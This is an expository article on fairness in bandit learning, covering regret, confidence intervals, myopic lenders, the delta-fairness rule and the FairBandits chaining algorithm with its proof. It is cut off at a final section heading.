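# Fairness in bandit learning as uniform random choice among near-optimal arms

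## Background: learning by choosing, and choosers who look only at today

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's outcome. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines can learn which pays best only by playing them. William Thompson proposed a method for two-armed problems in 1933, with clinical trials in mind (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, 2017). Websites now use bandit algorithms to pick headlines and advertisements.

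In research on fairness in bandit learning, the arms are people or groups of people who want to be chosen, for example for a loan, a place to stay, or a job. It is not yet clear which candidates are better, and the learner gathers evidence only about those it picks. One strict fairness rule requires the learner, while it is learning, to choose uniformly at random among all candidates not yet shown to be worse, and to drop candidates once the evidence shows that they are.

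### Arms, rounds and regret

In a simple example of a bandit problem, a lender can afford one loan a month, and the same k applicants apply every month. Each month is a round, and there are T rounds. The reward from a loan is 1 for full repayment, 0 for a default, and between 0 and 1 for partial repayment. Each applicant has a mean, or merit, unknown to the lender, which is the average reward that an endless run of loans to that applicant would produce. In the basic model in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the lender sees a reward only for the applicant who got the loan, and the reward from each loan is drawn independently from a fixed distribution for that applicant. The fixed distributions make the bandit "stochastic". This is a strong assumption because it means that nobody's prospects improve or worsen over time.

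Few people borrow hundreds of times, so the example is somewhat unrealistic if each arm is a single person. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) suggest a more realistic reading, in which a loan officer has already sorted the applicants into k classes and cannot tell the members of a class apart. Each arm is then a class, and its mean is the average reward from lending to its members.

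The history is the record of who got each past loan and how it went. Given the history, the lender's method determines each applicant's choice probability, which is the chance of getting this month's loan. A lender with a single favourite gives that applicant probability 1 and everyone else 0, while a lender who draws lots among four applicants gives each 0.25. Fairness claims in this field are about these probabilities rather than the result of any one round, because with only one loan to give, all but one applicant must go without.

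The usual yardstick for a learner is regret, the expected reward lost over all T rounds compared with always choosing the best arm:

regret = T × (highest mean) − (expected sum of the means of the arms chosen)

Suppose two applicants have means of 0.9 and 0.8 and the lender makes 1,000 loans. Always choosing the first earns 900 on average, while tossing a coin every month earns 850, for a regret of 50. How regret grows with T matters most. If it grows in proportion to T, the lender loses as much per loan at the end as at the start and has in effect learned nothing. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per loan falls towards zero. Slivkins shows that no method can keep regret below the order of √(kT) on every set of arms, and that good methods come close to this.

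### How far to trust an average

The average of an applicant's past rewards is only an estimate of the mean, and after a few loans it may be a bad one. A confidence interval is a range around the average that is wide enough to contain the true mean with some stated probability. Wassily Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994) supplies the standard tool for building one. For the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1, and for any margin c,

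chance that the average misses the mean by more than c ≤ 2·exp(−2nc²)

Here exp(−x) shrinks very fast as x grows, from 0.37 at x = 1 to less than 0.0001 at x = 10. After 100 loans, the chance that the average is off by more than 0.1 is at most 27 percent. After 400 loans, it is below one in a thousand. The inequality requires only that the rewards are independent and stay within their range, which makes it convenient but rather conservative. To get an interval, one picks a tolerable chance of error and solves for c. A 5 percent chance of error gives a margin of 0.136 after 100 loans and 0.068 after 400, so four times the data halves the margin.

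A learner needs a stronger guarantee than this because it uses every arm's interval in every round, and a 5 percent chance of error each time would soon add up. With k arms and at most T observations of each, there are at most kT different averages. If the interval around each average misses the true mean with probability at most δ/(kT), the chance that any of them misses is at most δ. *Feedback graph regret bounds for Thompson Sampling and UCB* (2019) gives the resulting margin after n observations as √(ln(2kT/δ)/(2n)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10 applicants, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.28 after 100 loans and 0.14 after 400. Because logarithms grow slowly, the intervals are only about twice as wide as before, even though they cover 100,000 averages at once.

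Hoeffding's inequality requires n to be fixed in advance, but the number of loans an applicant has had depends on how the earlier ones went. Slivkins handles this by imagining that each arm's rewards are written on a tape before the first round, and that the learner reads the next cell whenever it picks that arm. The first n cells are then independent draws for any fixed n, so the inequality applies to each possible n separately.

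### Two methods that explore

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods rank arms by the top of their intervals instead of the middle. A learner using UCB1, the version in Slivkins's textbook, tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the largest sum of average and margin. Suppose one applicant has averaged 0.60 over 400 loans and another 0.50 over 100. With the margins just computed, the tops of their intervals are 0.74 and 0.78, so the next loan goes to the second applicant, who has a lower average but fewer loans. The top of an interval can be high because the average is high or because there is little data, and Slivkins counts either as a reason to choose the arm. If the second applicant is in fact weaker, further loans will narrow the interval and lower its top.

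In Thompson sampling, the learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible mean instead of an interval. It draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's chance of being picked therefore equals the probability, given the history, that it is the best arm. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. The first two have been tried 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has been tried five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have the same average, 0.4, but only the third has a real chance of having a true mean above 0.6.

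### Who is chosen, who chooses and who can pay

So far, a single learner has made the choices and borne the consequences. On a lending or home-rental platform, these roles are split between different parties. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) uses the examples of Prosper, where individuals lend to one another, and Airbnb, where hosts accept or refuse guests. The borrowers and guests are the arms, and fairness is owed to them. The lender or host is the agent, who chooses among them. The principal is the platform, or a regulator behind it, which wants the choices to be fair and can offer the agent money but cannot choose for the agent. The principal may have legal reasons to care about fairness. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down, and Kannan and colleagues note that on a platform such as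 Prosper this duty falls on the company, although many separate lenders make the decisions.

The agent in this model is myopic. It takes the arm with the highest average reward so far, plus any payment on offer, and ignores what it could learn from a choice. This is a reasonable picture of an occasional user. A host who lets a room twice a year, for example, gains nothing from testing an unfamiliar kind of guest for the benefit of later hosts. Each round has a new agent, but all agents see the same history and follow the same rule, so Kannan and colleagues treat them as one. They also assume at least one past observation of every arm, so there is always an average to compare. To suggest that myopia matters in practice, they cite a study of Airbnb in which landlords with no earlier experience of minority renters were more likely to discriminate.

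The arms in this model do nothing, so an applicant's chance of repaying is the same after ten refusals as after ten loans. Other work drops that assumption. In Braverman, Mao and colleagues' *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (2017), each arm decides how much of its reward to pass on to the chooser. Some standard methods with excellent guarantees can then leave the chooser with almost nothing, because the arms can all settle into passing on very little. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) has the chooser add bonuses at the end. The arms in Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins's *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2023) are online workers who want as many jobs as possible for as little effort as possible, and who will work harder if good work brings more jobs. In the 2017 and 2023 papers the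 chooser is called the "principal", but in the lending case the chooser is the agent. This work matters for fairness because merit that looks fixed may partly be a response to how often someone gets picked.

### Unfairness without malice

A myopic agent can treat equally good applicants very unequally without any prejudice. Suppose two applicants both have a mean of 0.5, each repaying in full half the time and otherwise defaulting. Each gets one loan. The first repays and the second defaults, so their averages are 1 and 0, and the next loan goes to the first applicant. With more loans, the first applicant's average settles near 0.5, but it can never fall to 0 because it includes one success. The second applicant's average stays at 0 because the agent never lends to them again. The agent therefore keeps choosing the first applicant with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, even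 though their means are equal.

The agent permanently shuts out one applicant in three of the four equally likely outcomes of the two first loans. In two of these, one applicant repays and the other defaults, so the agent lends only to the one who repaid. In the third, both default, and the agent picks at random between the applicants, whose averages are both 0, until one of them repays. That applicant then gets every later loan.

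The agent's regret is zero even if it ignores one of the applicants, because both means are 0.5. An auditor who looked only at the lender's returns would therefore find nothing wrong. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) makes the general point that when arms are tied or nearly tied, a large imbalance in who gets chosen need not produce comparably large regret.

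When the means differ, the same mechanism does cost money. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, then with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 the better applicant defaults on the first loan and the worse one repays. The agent then loses 0.8 a round in expectation for as long as it goes on lending. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to T, as *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) observes of an example with the same odds.

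*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that starting with more than one observation does not rule out failure. A larger initial sample makes lock-in from an all-zero start exponentially rarer, but failure does not depend on such a start. In the paper's model, each agent judges an arm by any number within an interval of limited width around the arm's average, so some agents may be optimistic and others pessimistic. Nearly all of them can still end up choosing the worse arm, with a probability that does not shrink as more agents arrive. Pessimism does not help, but even a small fraction of optimists reduces the damage considerably. UCB1 avoids this failure because its intervals widen with the logarithm of T, which amounts to extreme optimism.

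Myopic choice can still do well when there are very many good arms, or when the individuals who turn up are so varied that the agent explores by accident. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the exact conditions under which it succeeds when the arms' rewards are related in some known way. These conditions hold only for problems so easy that any reasonable method would succeed. Letting each agent choose several times gives it some reason to experiment, but learning can still fail. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study two arms with a small penalty for every try, and find that for any fixed number of choices per agent, agents may still stop using the good arm after a few tries.

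Methods that explore do go back to the second applicant. Over 1,000 rounds, a lender following UCB1 would make one more loan to the first applicant and then return to the second, however that loan turned out. A lender using Thompson sampling, starting from the belief that every mean is equally likely, would give the second applicant a one-in-six chance of the next loan. But the first applicant would have a five-in-six chance, although the two are of equal merit and the only evidence is one loan each. UCB1 also treats them unequally, because it chooses one applicant with certainty in each round. Both methods explore to find the best arm, and neither has a rule against favouring one applicant before the evidence can justify it.

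## The strict view: favour no arm until it is shown to be better

Joseph and colleagues proposed a rule, δ-fairness, that forbids such early favouritism. A learner may choose one arm with higher probability than another only if the first arm's mean reward is strictly higher. Later papers often call this idea "meritocratic fairness".

### The definition

In the basic model, a learner is δ-fair if, for every possible set of reward distributions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the history, in every round t and for every pair of arms i and j:

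πᵢ(t) > πⱼ(t) only if μᵢ > μⱼ

Here μᵢ is arm i's mean reward, πᵢ(t) is the probability of choosing it in round t, and δ is a small failure probability fixed in advance, such as 0.05. Because the condition says "only if", it allows a higher choice probability for an arm with a higher mean but doesn't require one.

The guarantee has to hold "for every possible set of reward distributions", so a lucky guess is not enough. A lender who always picks the first applicant is therefore not δ-fair. The choice is fair if that applicant happens to be the best, but unfair in every round if another is at least as good.

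The allowance δ covers misleading evidence, such as a good applicant's streak of bad luck. It applies to whole runs of T rounds, not to single rounds. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of runs must contain no unfair round, so a learner that acted unfairly in one round of every run would fail.

Kannan and colleagues build the same definition in two steps. They call a learner fair in round t, given a history, if the condition above holds for every pair of arms in that round. They call it fair overall if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is fair in all T rounds. Judging each round separately lets them count unfair rounds, and they also define a weaker standard that allows up to g of them.

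Kannan and colleagues, whose version also involves payments, apply the fairness test to the principal's randomness and the agent's combined. A myopic agent's choice is usually certain once it has seen the principal's offer, so that choice would look like favouritism if judged alone. But if the principal draws one of three applicants at random and offers the agent enough money to pick that one, each applicant has a one-in-three chance before the draw.

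### Three arms with known means

Suppose arms A, B and C have means of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The table compares six ways of dividing the choice probabilities in one round. The last column gives the expected reward lost in that round, compared with choosing A or B.

| A (0.8) | B (0.8) | C (0.5) | Verdict | Reason | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Fair | No arm has an advantage | 0.10 |
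| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Fair | Only C gets less, and C is worse | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Fair | Only C gets less, and C is worse | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Unfair | A gets more than B, which is equally good | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Unfair | A gets more than B, which is equally good | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Unfair | C gets more than A and B, which are better | 0.18 |

A and B have equal means, so they must have equal probabilities, since one arm may have a higher probability than another only if its mean is strictly higher. The fair choices in this example are therefore exactly those that give A and B the same probability, between 1/3 and 1/2, and leave the rest to C. Loss is again a poor guide to fairness, because always choosing A is unfair but loses nothing, while the fair draw among all three loses 0.10 a round.

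The rule sets almost no limit on how much more often a learner may choose a better arm. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object that even a slightly better arm may receive every selection. If A's mean were 0.81 instead of 0.80, for instance, the fourth row would become fair. In their example, one arm always pays 1, and another pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The means are 1 and 0.8, so the learner may choose the first arm every time, although the second would have paid more in 40 percent of rounds.

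δ-fairness allows a learner to keep choosing uniformly at random even when one arm is far better than the rest. A lender who did so forever would be perfectly fair by this definition but would never use anything they learned. Joseph and colleagues exclude this lender by also requiring low regret.

### From no knowledge to full knowledge

Before the first round, the learner has no history. If it gives applicant 1 a higher probability than applicant 2, the first round is unfair whenever applicant 2's mean is at least as high as applicant 1's. The allowance δ does not cover this, because the learner would make the same choice in every run. The argument applies to every pair, so each of the k applicants must get a probability of 1/k. Kannan and colleagues use the fact that, for a principal who knows nothing, uniform choice is the only distribution that is fair for all possible means.

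A little evidence is not enough to justify favouring an arm. If the two equally good applicants from the earlier example each get one loan, one repays and the other defaults in half of all runs. A lender who then favours the one who repaid acts unfairly in at least half of all runs, far more often than a δ of 0.05 allows.

Suppose instead that the lender draws lots until each applicant has had three loans. It then drops an applicant only if all of that applicant's loans defaulted and all of the other's were repaid in full. If the applicants are equally good, the chance of this happening is at most 2 × (1/4)³, or about 0.03. The chance of wrongly dropping a better applicant is lower. This lender is δ-fair for δ = 0.05, but it wastes nearly all its evidence, because after any other record it draws lots forever.

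A learner that knows all the means can avoid this difficulty by choosing uniformly among the arms with the highest mean, as in the third row of the table. This choice is fair and has zero regret. Joseph and colleagues conclude that their rule allows a learner to follow the best policy but can hinder learning it.

*Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) points out that an ordinary learner can be unfair both when it explores and when it exploits. Exploring can favour arms for being uncertain rather than good, and exploiting favours the arm that looks best, though the learner may be wrong about it. The paper's solution is to start by choosing uniformly among all the arms, then move towards the best ones without favouring any arm before it is shown to be better.

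As it learns, the algorithm chooses uniformly among "near-optimal" arms, meaning arms that the data cannot yet separate from the best one. Such an arm can be quite bad, because its mean need not lie within any fixed distance of the best.

The intervals described earlier were for 10 applicants, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05. If each applicant's observed average equals their true mean, these intervals separate applicants with means of 0.9 and 0.5 only after each has had about 190 loans. Applicants with means of 0.90 and 0.89 would need about 300,000 loans each, so 10,000 rounds are too few to separate them. With enough rounds, however, the learner would be free to drop the applicant with the mean of 0.89.

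The algorithm for linear rewards in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* compares estimates against a distance, but the distance shrinks over the rounds. If the data cannot separate arm A from arm B, or B from arm C, then A and B must have the same probability of being chosen, and so must B and C. A and C must therefore have the same probability too, even if the data clearly show that A is better.

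### The case for such a strict rule

Kannan and colleagues explain the rule through an imaginary auditor who knows every arm's true mean and reviews the platform's past decisions. Fairness requires that the auditor never finds a worse individual favoured over a better one. This test is demanding because a decision made in honest ignorance can still fail it. A lender may believe, on the evidence of one loan each, that the first applicant is better, but the auditor compares the lender's selection probabilities with the applicants' true means, not with the lender's beliefs.

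In practice, auditors don't know the true means, so inspecting a lender's decisions afterwards cannot show whether they were fair. An applicant who wants assurance has to rely on a proof about the lender's method.

*Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* presents its rule as a mathematical version of the philosopher John Rawls's principle of "fair equality of opportunity". This principle holds that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects wherever they start in society. Joseph and colleagues also draw support from American discrimination law, citing Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Burger wrote that Congress had made qualifications "the controlling factor" and had not ordered employers to prefer less qualified people because of their origins.

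The link with Rawls is looser than the title suggests. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) distinguishes his principle from formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", which requires only that a position be open to everyone with the relevant attributes. An employer who requires the same degree from men and women can satisfy formal equality even if prejudice has kept women out of higher education. Rawls also wanted people's chances of becoming qualified to be free of such arbitrary influences.

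δ-fairness compares applicants by the merit they have now, however they came by it. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address inequities "outside the model". If historical disadvantage has left one group with lower expected rewards whatever its members' features, the agent may favour the other group. Whether reward is a sound measure of merit at all is a separate dispute.

One reason to require fairness in every round is that large machine-learning systems never stop learning, so a rule that allowed unfairness during training might allow it permanently. Joseph and colleagues, in the Rawlsian paper, also reject a weaker rule under which only a small fraction of rounds may be unfair. A learner could satisfy that rule while always preferring less qualified white male lawyers to more qualified female scientists, as long as the two groups seldom competed, and the same people would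 then bear all the unfairness.

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* extends this reasoning. In one of its examples, a short-video platform chooses which creator's clip to show. The context is the viewer's profile, and a creator's merit may vary with the kind of viewer. The paper's definition requires fair probabilities for every kind of viewer who could arrive, not just those who did. Otherwise a platform could treat creators unfairly for rare kinds of viewers without anyone being able to tell from the records.

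### Individuals instead of group averages

Many fairness rules compare groups. The best known is statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates. If 30 percent of applicants from one group get loans, 30 percent from every other group should too. When each arm is a group and the learner picks one per round, Liu and colleagues suggest the equivalent would be choosing all arms with equal probability forever. δ-fairness allows this, but it also allows the learner to drop a group completely once the evidence shows that its mean is lower.

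That is harsh if the learner knows nothing about a person except their group. In the fuller version of the model, each round brings one applicant from each group, and the learner sees each applicant's features, such as income and education. Merit then means the expected reward from that applicant, and the rule compares individual applicants instead of group means. Joseph and colleagues accept that a group with lower average creditworthiness may receive fewer loans. But in any round where its applicant is at least as creditworthy as another group's, the lender may not favour the other applicant.

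The model also allows features to mean different things in different groups. A college degree may be a good sign of creditworthiness in general but a poor one in a group whose members could rarely afford college. A lender who used one formula for everybody would turn down good applicants from that group for lacking a degree. Joseph and colleagues therefore give each group its own formula, which departs from the idea that fairness means ignoring group membership.

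Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) make the main argument against parity in *Fairness Through Awareness*, where they describe ways to satisfy parity while treating individuals badly. A firm could deliberately select unqualified members of a minority to "prove" later that hiring from it is a waste. In a milder variant, a firm under audit interviews enough minority candidates but takes little care to invite the strongest ones. Ignoring cultural differences between groups can also do harm. Suppose the most talented students in one group go into engineering, while those in another go into finance. An employer who recruits only from finance may take equal shares of both groups and still miss the best people in the first group.

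δ-fairness blocks the firm that selects weak minority candidates whenever a stronger candidate from another group is competing for the same place. It does not help the talented engineers if they never enter the pool, because the rule covers only the arms on offer. Parity also has a cost in accuracy: if groups really do repay at different rates, a lender who must select them equally cannot always pick the best applicants.

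### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different rule for individuals: similar people should receive similar treatment. It requires a distance d between any two people, close to 0 for people who are alike in the respects that matter and close to 1 for people who are very different. The difference in their treatment must be no greater than this distance. In the bandit version used by Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, the condition in each round is

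|πᵢ(t) − πⱼ(t)| ≤ d(i, j)

For two applicants at a distance of 0.1, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 are acceptable, but 0.6 and 0.4 are not.

Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, class both rules as individual fairness, and Gillen and colleagues describe δ-fairness as a variant of Dwork's rule that uses expected reward to measure distance. Neither rule implies the other, because Dwork's rule limits how far the probabilities of choosing two arms may differ, while δ-fairness forbids favouring the worse arm. If two arms have means of 0.81 and 0.80, and the distance between them is the difference in means, a δ-fair learner that knows the means may choose the better arm every time. Dwork's rule would let the probability of choosing that arm exceed the other's by at most 0.01. But it would also allow probabilities of 0.495 for the better arm and 0.505 for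 the worse one, which δ-fairness forbids.

The rules also differ in when they conflict with maximizing reward. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Dwork's rule to the people who arrive in different rounds, with the possible decisions as the arms. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1 and earns more by approving a loan than by refusing it when the score is above 0.5. Without a fairness rule, the lender approves only applicants who score above 0.5, so two nearly identical applicants can get opposite decisions.

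Now suppose that the approval probability may change by at most 0.2 for each 0.1 of score. It could rise steadily from 0 at a score of 0.25 to 1 at a score of 0.75. An applicant with a score of 0.4 would then have a 30 percent chance of getting a loan the lender would rather refuse. The lender continues to lose from such loans even when it knows everything, whereas a fully informed learner loses nothing under δ-fairness.

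Dwork's rule is also difficult to apply because somebody must supply the distance. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing one for public debate, and admit that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their approach. Gillen and colleagues assume a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot state a formula. In each round, the regulator tells the learner only which pairs it treated too differently.

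δ-fairness avoids the problem by using the reward, which the learner is already trying to estimate. The price is that fairness can then never pull against the reward. A college that wants to favour disadvantaged applicants, even at some cost in expected grades, can build that aim into a distance, but it cannot express it through δ-fairness if grades are the reward.

Joseph and colleagues also consider a weaker version of their rule, which requires only that arms with equal means have equal choice probabilities. This is a special case of Dwork's rule, with a distance of 0 between arms of equal mean and 1 between all others. The last row of the table would be fair under this version because A and B have the same probability, even though C is worse and three times as likely to be chosen as either. Joseph and colleagues prefer the stricter version for that reason.

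Restricting the rule to ties gives a learner surprisingly little extra freedom. A learner with few observations cannot rule out a tie, so it must still choose uniformly at random. Once two confidence intervals no longer overlap, they show both that the means differ and which is higher. All of Joseph and colleagues' results, including their lower bounds on regret, therefore hold for the tie-only rule as well.

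## How confidence intervals certify fair play

FairBandits, the algorithm that Joseph and colleagues designed to satisfy δ-fairness, keeps a confidence interval around each applicant's average. While two applicants' intervals overlap, the two may be equally good, so the lender must give them the same chance of a loan. For this to be fair, the intervals must be wide enough that they very likely contain the true averages in every round. The lender also needs a rule for cases where A's interval overlaps B's and B's overlaps C's, but A's does not overlap C's.

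### The radius of an interval

Before the first loan, every applicant's interval runs from 0 to 1, because the lender knows nothing. After each round, the lender updates the interval of the applicant who just got the loan. If t rounds have passed and that applicant has had n loans, the new interval extends on either side of the average by

radius = √( ln( (π(t+1))² / (3δ) ) / (2n) )

As before, quadrupling the number of loans n halves the radius. The number of rounds t and the failure probability δ have little effect because they are inside the logarithm. With δ = 0.05, t = 3,000 and n = 1,000, the radius is 0.10. Multiplying t by ten while keeping n fixed would raise it to 0.111, and dividing δ by ten instead would raise it to 0.106.

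The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n loans, the chance that the average misses the mean by more than the radius is at most

2·exp(−2n × radius²) = 6δ / (π²(t+1)²)

The n cancels, leaving an error allowance for each round that shrinks with the square of the number of rounds. After 3,000 rounds it is about three in a billion. The π is there because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, which makes the allowances for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on add up to exactly δ. The lender can therefore continue for any number of rounds without exceeding a total allowance of δ.

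The margin in the background section, √(ln(2kT/δ)/(2n)), works only if the lender knows the total number of rounds T in advance. With three applicants and T = 10,000, that margin would be 0.084 after 1,000 loans. The intervals that don't require knowing T are about a fifth wider here.

The allowances have to cover the whole run because δ-fairness applies to the whole run, and one wrong interval, for any applicant in any round, could make a round unfair. A lender who wanted a single 95 percent interval for one applicant after 1,000 loans could use a margin of 0.043. FairBandits' intervals are more than twice as wide because the lender uses them every round.

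This makes the algorithm slow to act on even extreme evidence. Suppose two applicants have had the same number of loans, and one has always repaid while the other has always defaulted. With δ = 0.05, their intervals overlap until each has had 24 loans. The lender in the earlier example, who tested for the same pattern only once, needed only three loans per applicant.

### A gap in the proof and how to close it

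Joseph and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every applicant's interval contains that applicant's true mean in every round. Their proof, in the paper's appendix, bounds the chance that an arbitrary applicant's interval misses the true mean in a given round, then adds these bounds over all rounds. This limits the chance of a miss to δ for one applicant, but only to kδ across k applicants. With 10 applicants and δ = 0.05, a wrong interval could occur in up to half of all runs.

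The proof also treats the number of loans n as fixed, although it depends on how earlier loans turned out. In an example from Slivkins, a learner picks an arm in the first two rounds, picks it again in the third only if both rewards were 0, and then never returns to it. If the arm has been picked three times, its average cannot be above 1/3, however good the arm is. The dependence is weaker in FairBandits because it chooses at random, but an applicant's count may still have stopped at 60 because those 60 loans went badly.

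The lender can fix both problems by replacing δ with δ/k in the formula, which gives each applicant an equal share of the allowance. We can then handle the random count with Slivkins's device of writing each applicant's rewards on a tape in advance. An applicant cannot have had more loans than there have been rounds, so t is at least n, and the radius is at least as large as it would be with n in place of t. So for each n we only have to check the average of the first n cells on the tape, and the chance that it misses by more than the radius is at most 6δ/(kπ²(n+1)²). Adding these chances for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives about 0.39δ/k per applicant, or 0.39δ for all k applicants.

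Without the division by k, the same calculation gives a total of about 0.39kδ. For two applicants this is 0.78δ, which is within the allowance, so the original formula is already wide enough. For three it is 1.18δ, which exceeds the allowance.

The correction widens the intervals only slightly, because it just adds ln k to the numerator inside the square root. In the example with three applicants and 1,000 loans each, it raises the radius from 0.101 to 0.103. Even with 1,000 applicants, the radius for someone with 1,000 loans after 3,000 rounds would be only 0.116. The gap is therefore a flaw in the written proof and doesn't undermine the method. Joseph and colleagues do divide the allowance by the number of arms in the same paper's algorithm for applicants with individual features.

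The radius above is wide enough only if the recorded rewards are genuine. A seller on a platform that ranks sellers by their ratings, for instance, may buy favourable reviews. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* shows that an attacker who falsifies a small total amount of reward can make the number of unfair rounds grow in proportion to T, while regret grows no faster than before. False reports could lead the lender to drop one of two equally good applicants, which costs the lender nothing.

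The paper's remedy is to require stronger evidence before treating anyone unequally, with the increase depending on how much manipulation the platform expects. In the basic model, if the falsified amounts add up to at most C, they can shift an average over n loans by at most C/n, so adding C/n to the radius keeps the interval valid. With C = 50 and 1,000 loans, the radius would grow from 0.10 to 0.15.

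### Linked and chained applicants

Two applicants are linked if their confidence intervals overlap, even at a single point, and chained if a sequence of links connects them. In each round, FairBandits finds the applicant in the active set whose interval has the highest upper end, keeps in the active set only that applicant and those chained to them, and picks one of the remaining applicants uniformly at random.

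Consider three new applicants after 3,000 rounds, with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 loans each. The radius is about 0.10.

| Applicant | Average | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

A and B are linked because their confidence intervals overlap between 0.60 and 0.65, and B and C are linked because theirs overlap between 0.45 and 0.50. A and C are not linked. The lowest value in A's interval is 0.10 above the highest value in C's, so the lender can be confident that A is better than C. But B connects them in a chain, so FairBandits gives each of the three a one-in-three chance of the next loan.

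To see why, consider two possibilities that both fit the intervals:

- The means are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.40. A and B are equally good, so they must have the same choice probability.
- The means are 0.70, 0.48 and 0.48. B and C are equally good, so they must have the same choice probability.

The lender does not know whether B is as good as A, as bad as C, or neither, so it has to set probabilities that would be fair if either tie were real. A must therefore have the same probability as B, and B the same as C, which leaves one-third each. The three cannot all be equally good, because B cannot tie with both A and C. They get equal chances only because the lender cannot rule out either tie.

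Every compromise is unfair in one of the two cases. A lender who drops C and tosses a coin between A and B favours B over C, which is unfair if B and C both have means of 0.48. Choosing A with probability one half and B and C with probability one quarter each is unfair if A and B both have means of 0.62. Smaller differences would not solve this, because δ-fairness forbids giving one of two equally good applicants any advantage.

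The lender keeps drawing lots among the three applicants because its confidence intervals have to be reliable over an unlimited number of rounds. If it compared the applicants only once, using the margin of 0.043, none of the intervals would overlap and A would clearly be the best. If the averages stayed the same, the wider intervals would separate after about 1,900 loans to each applicant, and the lender could then drop B and C.

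The 2026 paper on attack-resistant fairness still uses chaining in its algorithm for linear rewards. It calls the situation where a fair learner must keep randomizing a "Fairness-Induced Confusion Zone".

One little-known applicant can link two well-known ones. Suppose A's interval is 0.78 to 0.82 and C's is 0.28 to 0.32, so A is better by at least 0.46. If B's interval is 0.25 to 0.85, B might be as good as A or as bad as C, and the lender must give all three equal chances. An applicant with no loans at all has an interval from 0 to 1, which overlaps everyone's. On a real platform, new people keep arriving, and each one who competed on these terms would force the lender to choose uniformly at random among all applicants.

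The basic model avoids this problem because all applicants are present from the start. FairBandits also gives everyone in the active set the same chance in each round, so they receive similar numbers of loans. Joseph and colleagues prove a lower limit on these numbers. For three applicants who are all still active after 3,000 rounds, the limit is about 820 loans each, compared with an average of 1,000, and the chance that any of them has had fewer is negligible.

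### Why the draw is fair

The proof that FairBandits is δ-fair starts by assuming that every arm's confidence interval contains its true mean in every round. Slivkins calls this the "clean event". With the corrected radius, it has probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the proof applies to any run in which the clean event holds and uses no further probability theory.

The next step is to show that everyone in the chained set is strictly better than everyone outside it. Because links connect all the members of the set, their intervals together cover an unbroken stretch of the scale, and its top is the highest point that any active applicant's interval reaches. Now take an active applicant j who is not in the set. If j's interval touched the stretch, j would be linked to a member and would therefore belong to the set. The interval cannot lie above the stretch either, because no active applicant's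 interval reaches higher. It must lie entirely below. For any member i, this gives

mean of j ≤ top of j's interval < bottom of i's interval ≤ mean of i

The outer two inequalities hold because the intervals contain the true means. The middle one is strict because intervals that only touch count as overlapping.

An applicant whom the lender dropped in an earlier round is still strictly worse than everyone in the active set, even if their intervals overlap again. This overlap can happen because the lender no longer updates the dropped applicant's interval, while a run of defaults can lower the intervals of the remaining applicants. When the lender dropped that applicant, the intervals showed that everyone who stayed was strictly better. Everyone in the active set now was also in it then, because the set can only shrink, and the model assumes that applicants' means never change.

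All applicants in the chained set have the same probability of being chosen, and all applicants outside it have probability zero. An applicant inside the set therefore has a higher probability than one outside it, and also has a higher mean. No pair violates the rule in any round, so the algorithm is δ-fair.

The proof does not use the order of the averages within the set. In the example with three applicants, the true means could be 0.61 for A and 0.64 for B, which would make B better despite its lower average. The draw would still be fair because it gives A no advantage over B.

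### Other sets among which a lender may draw lots

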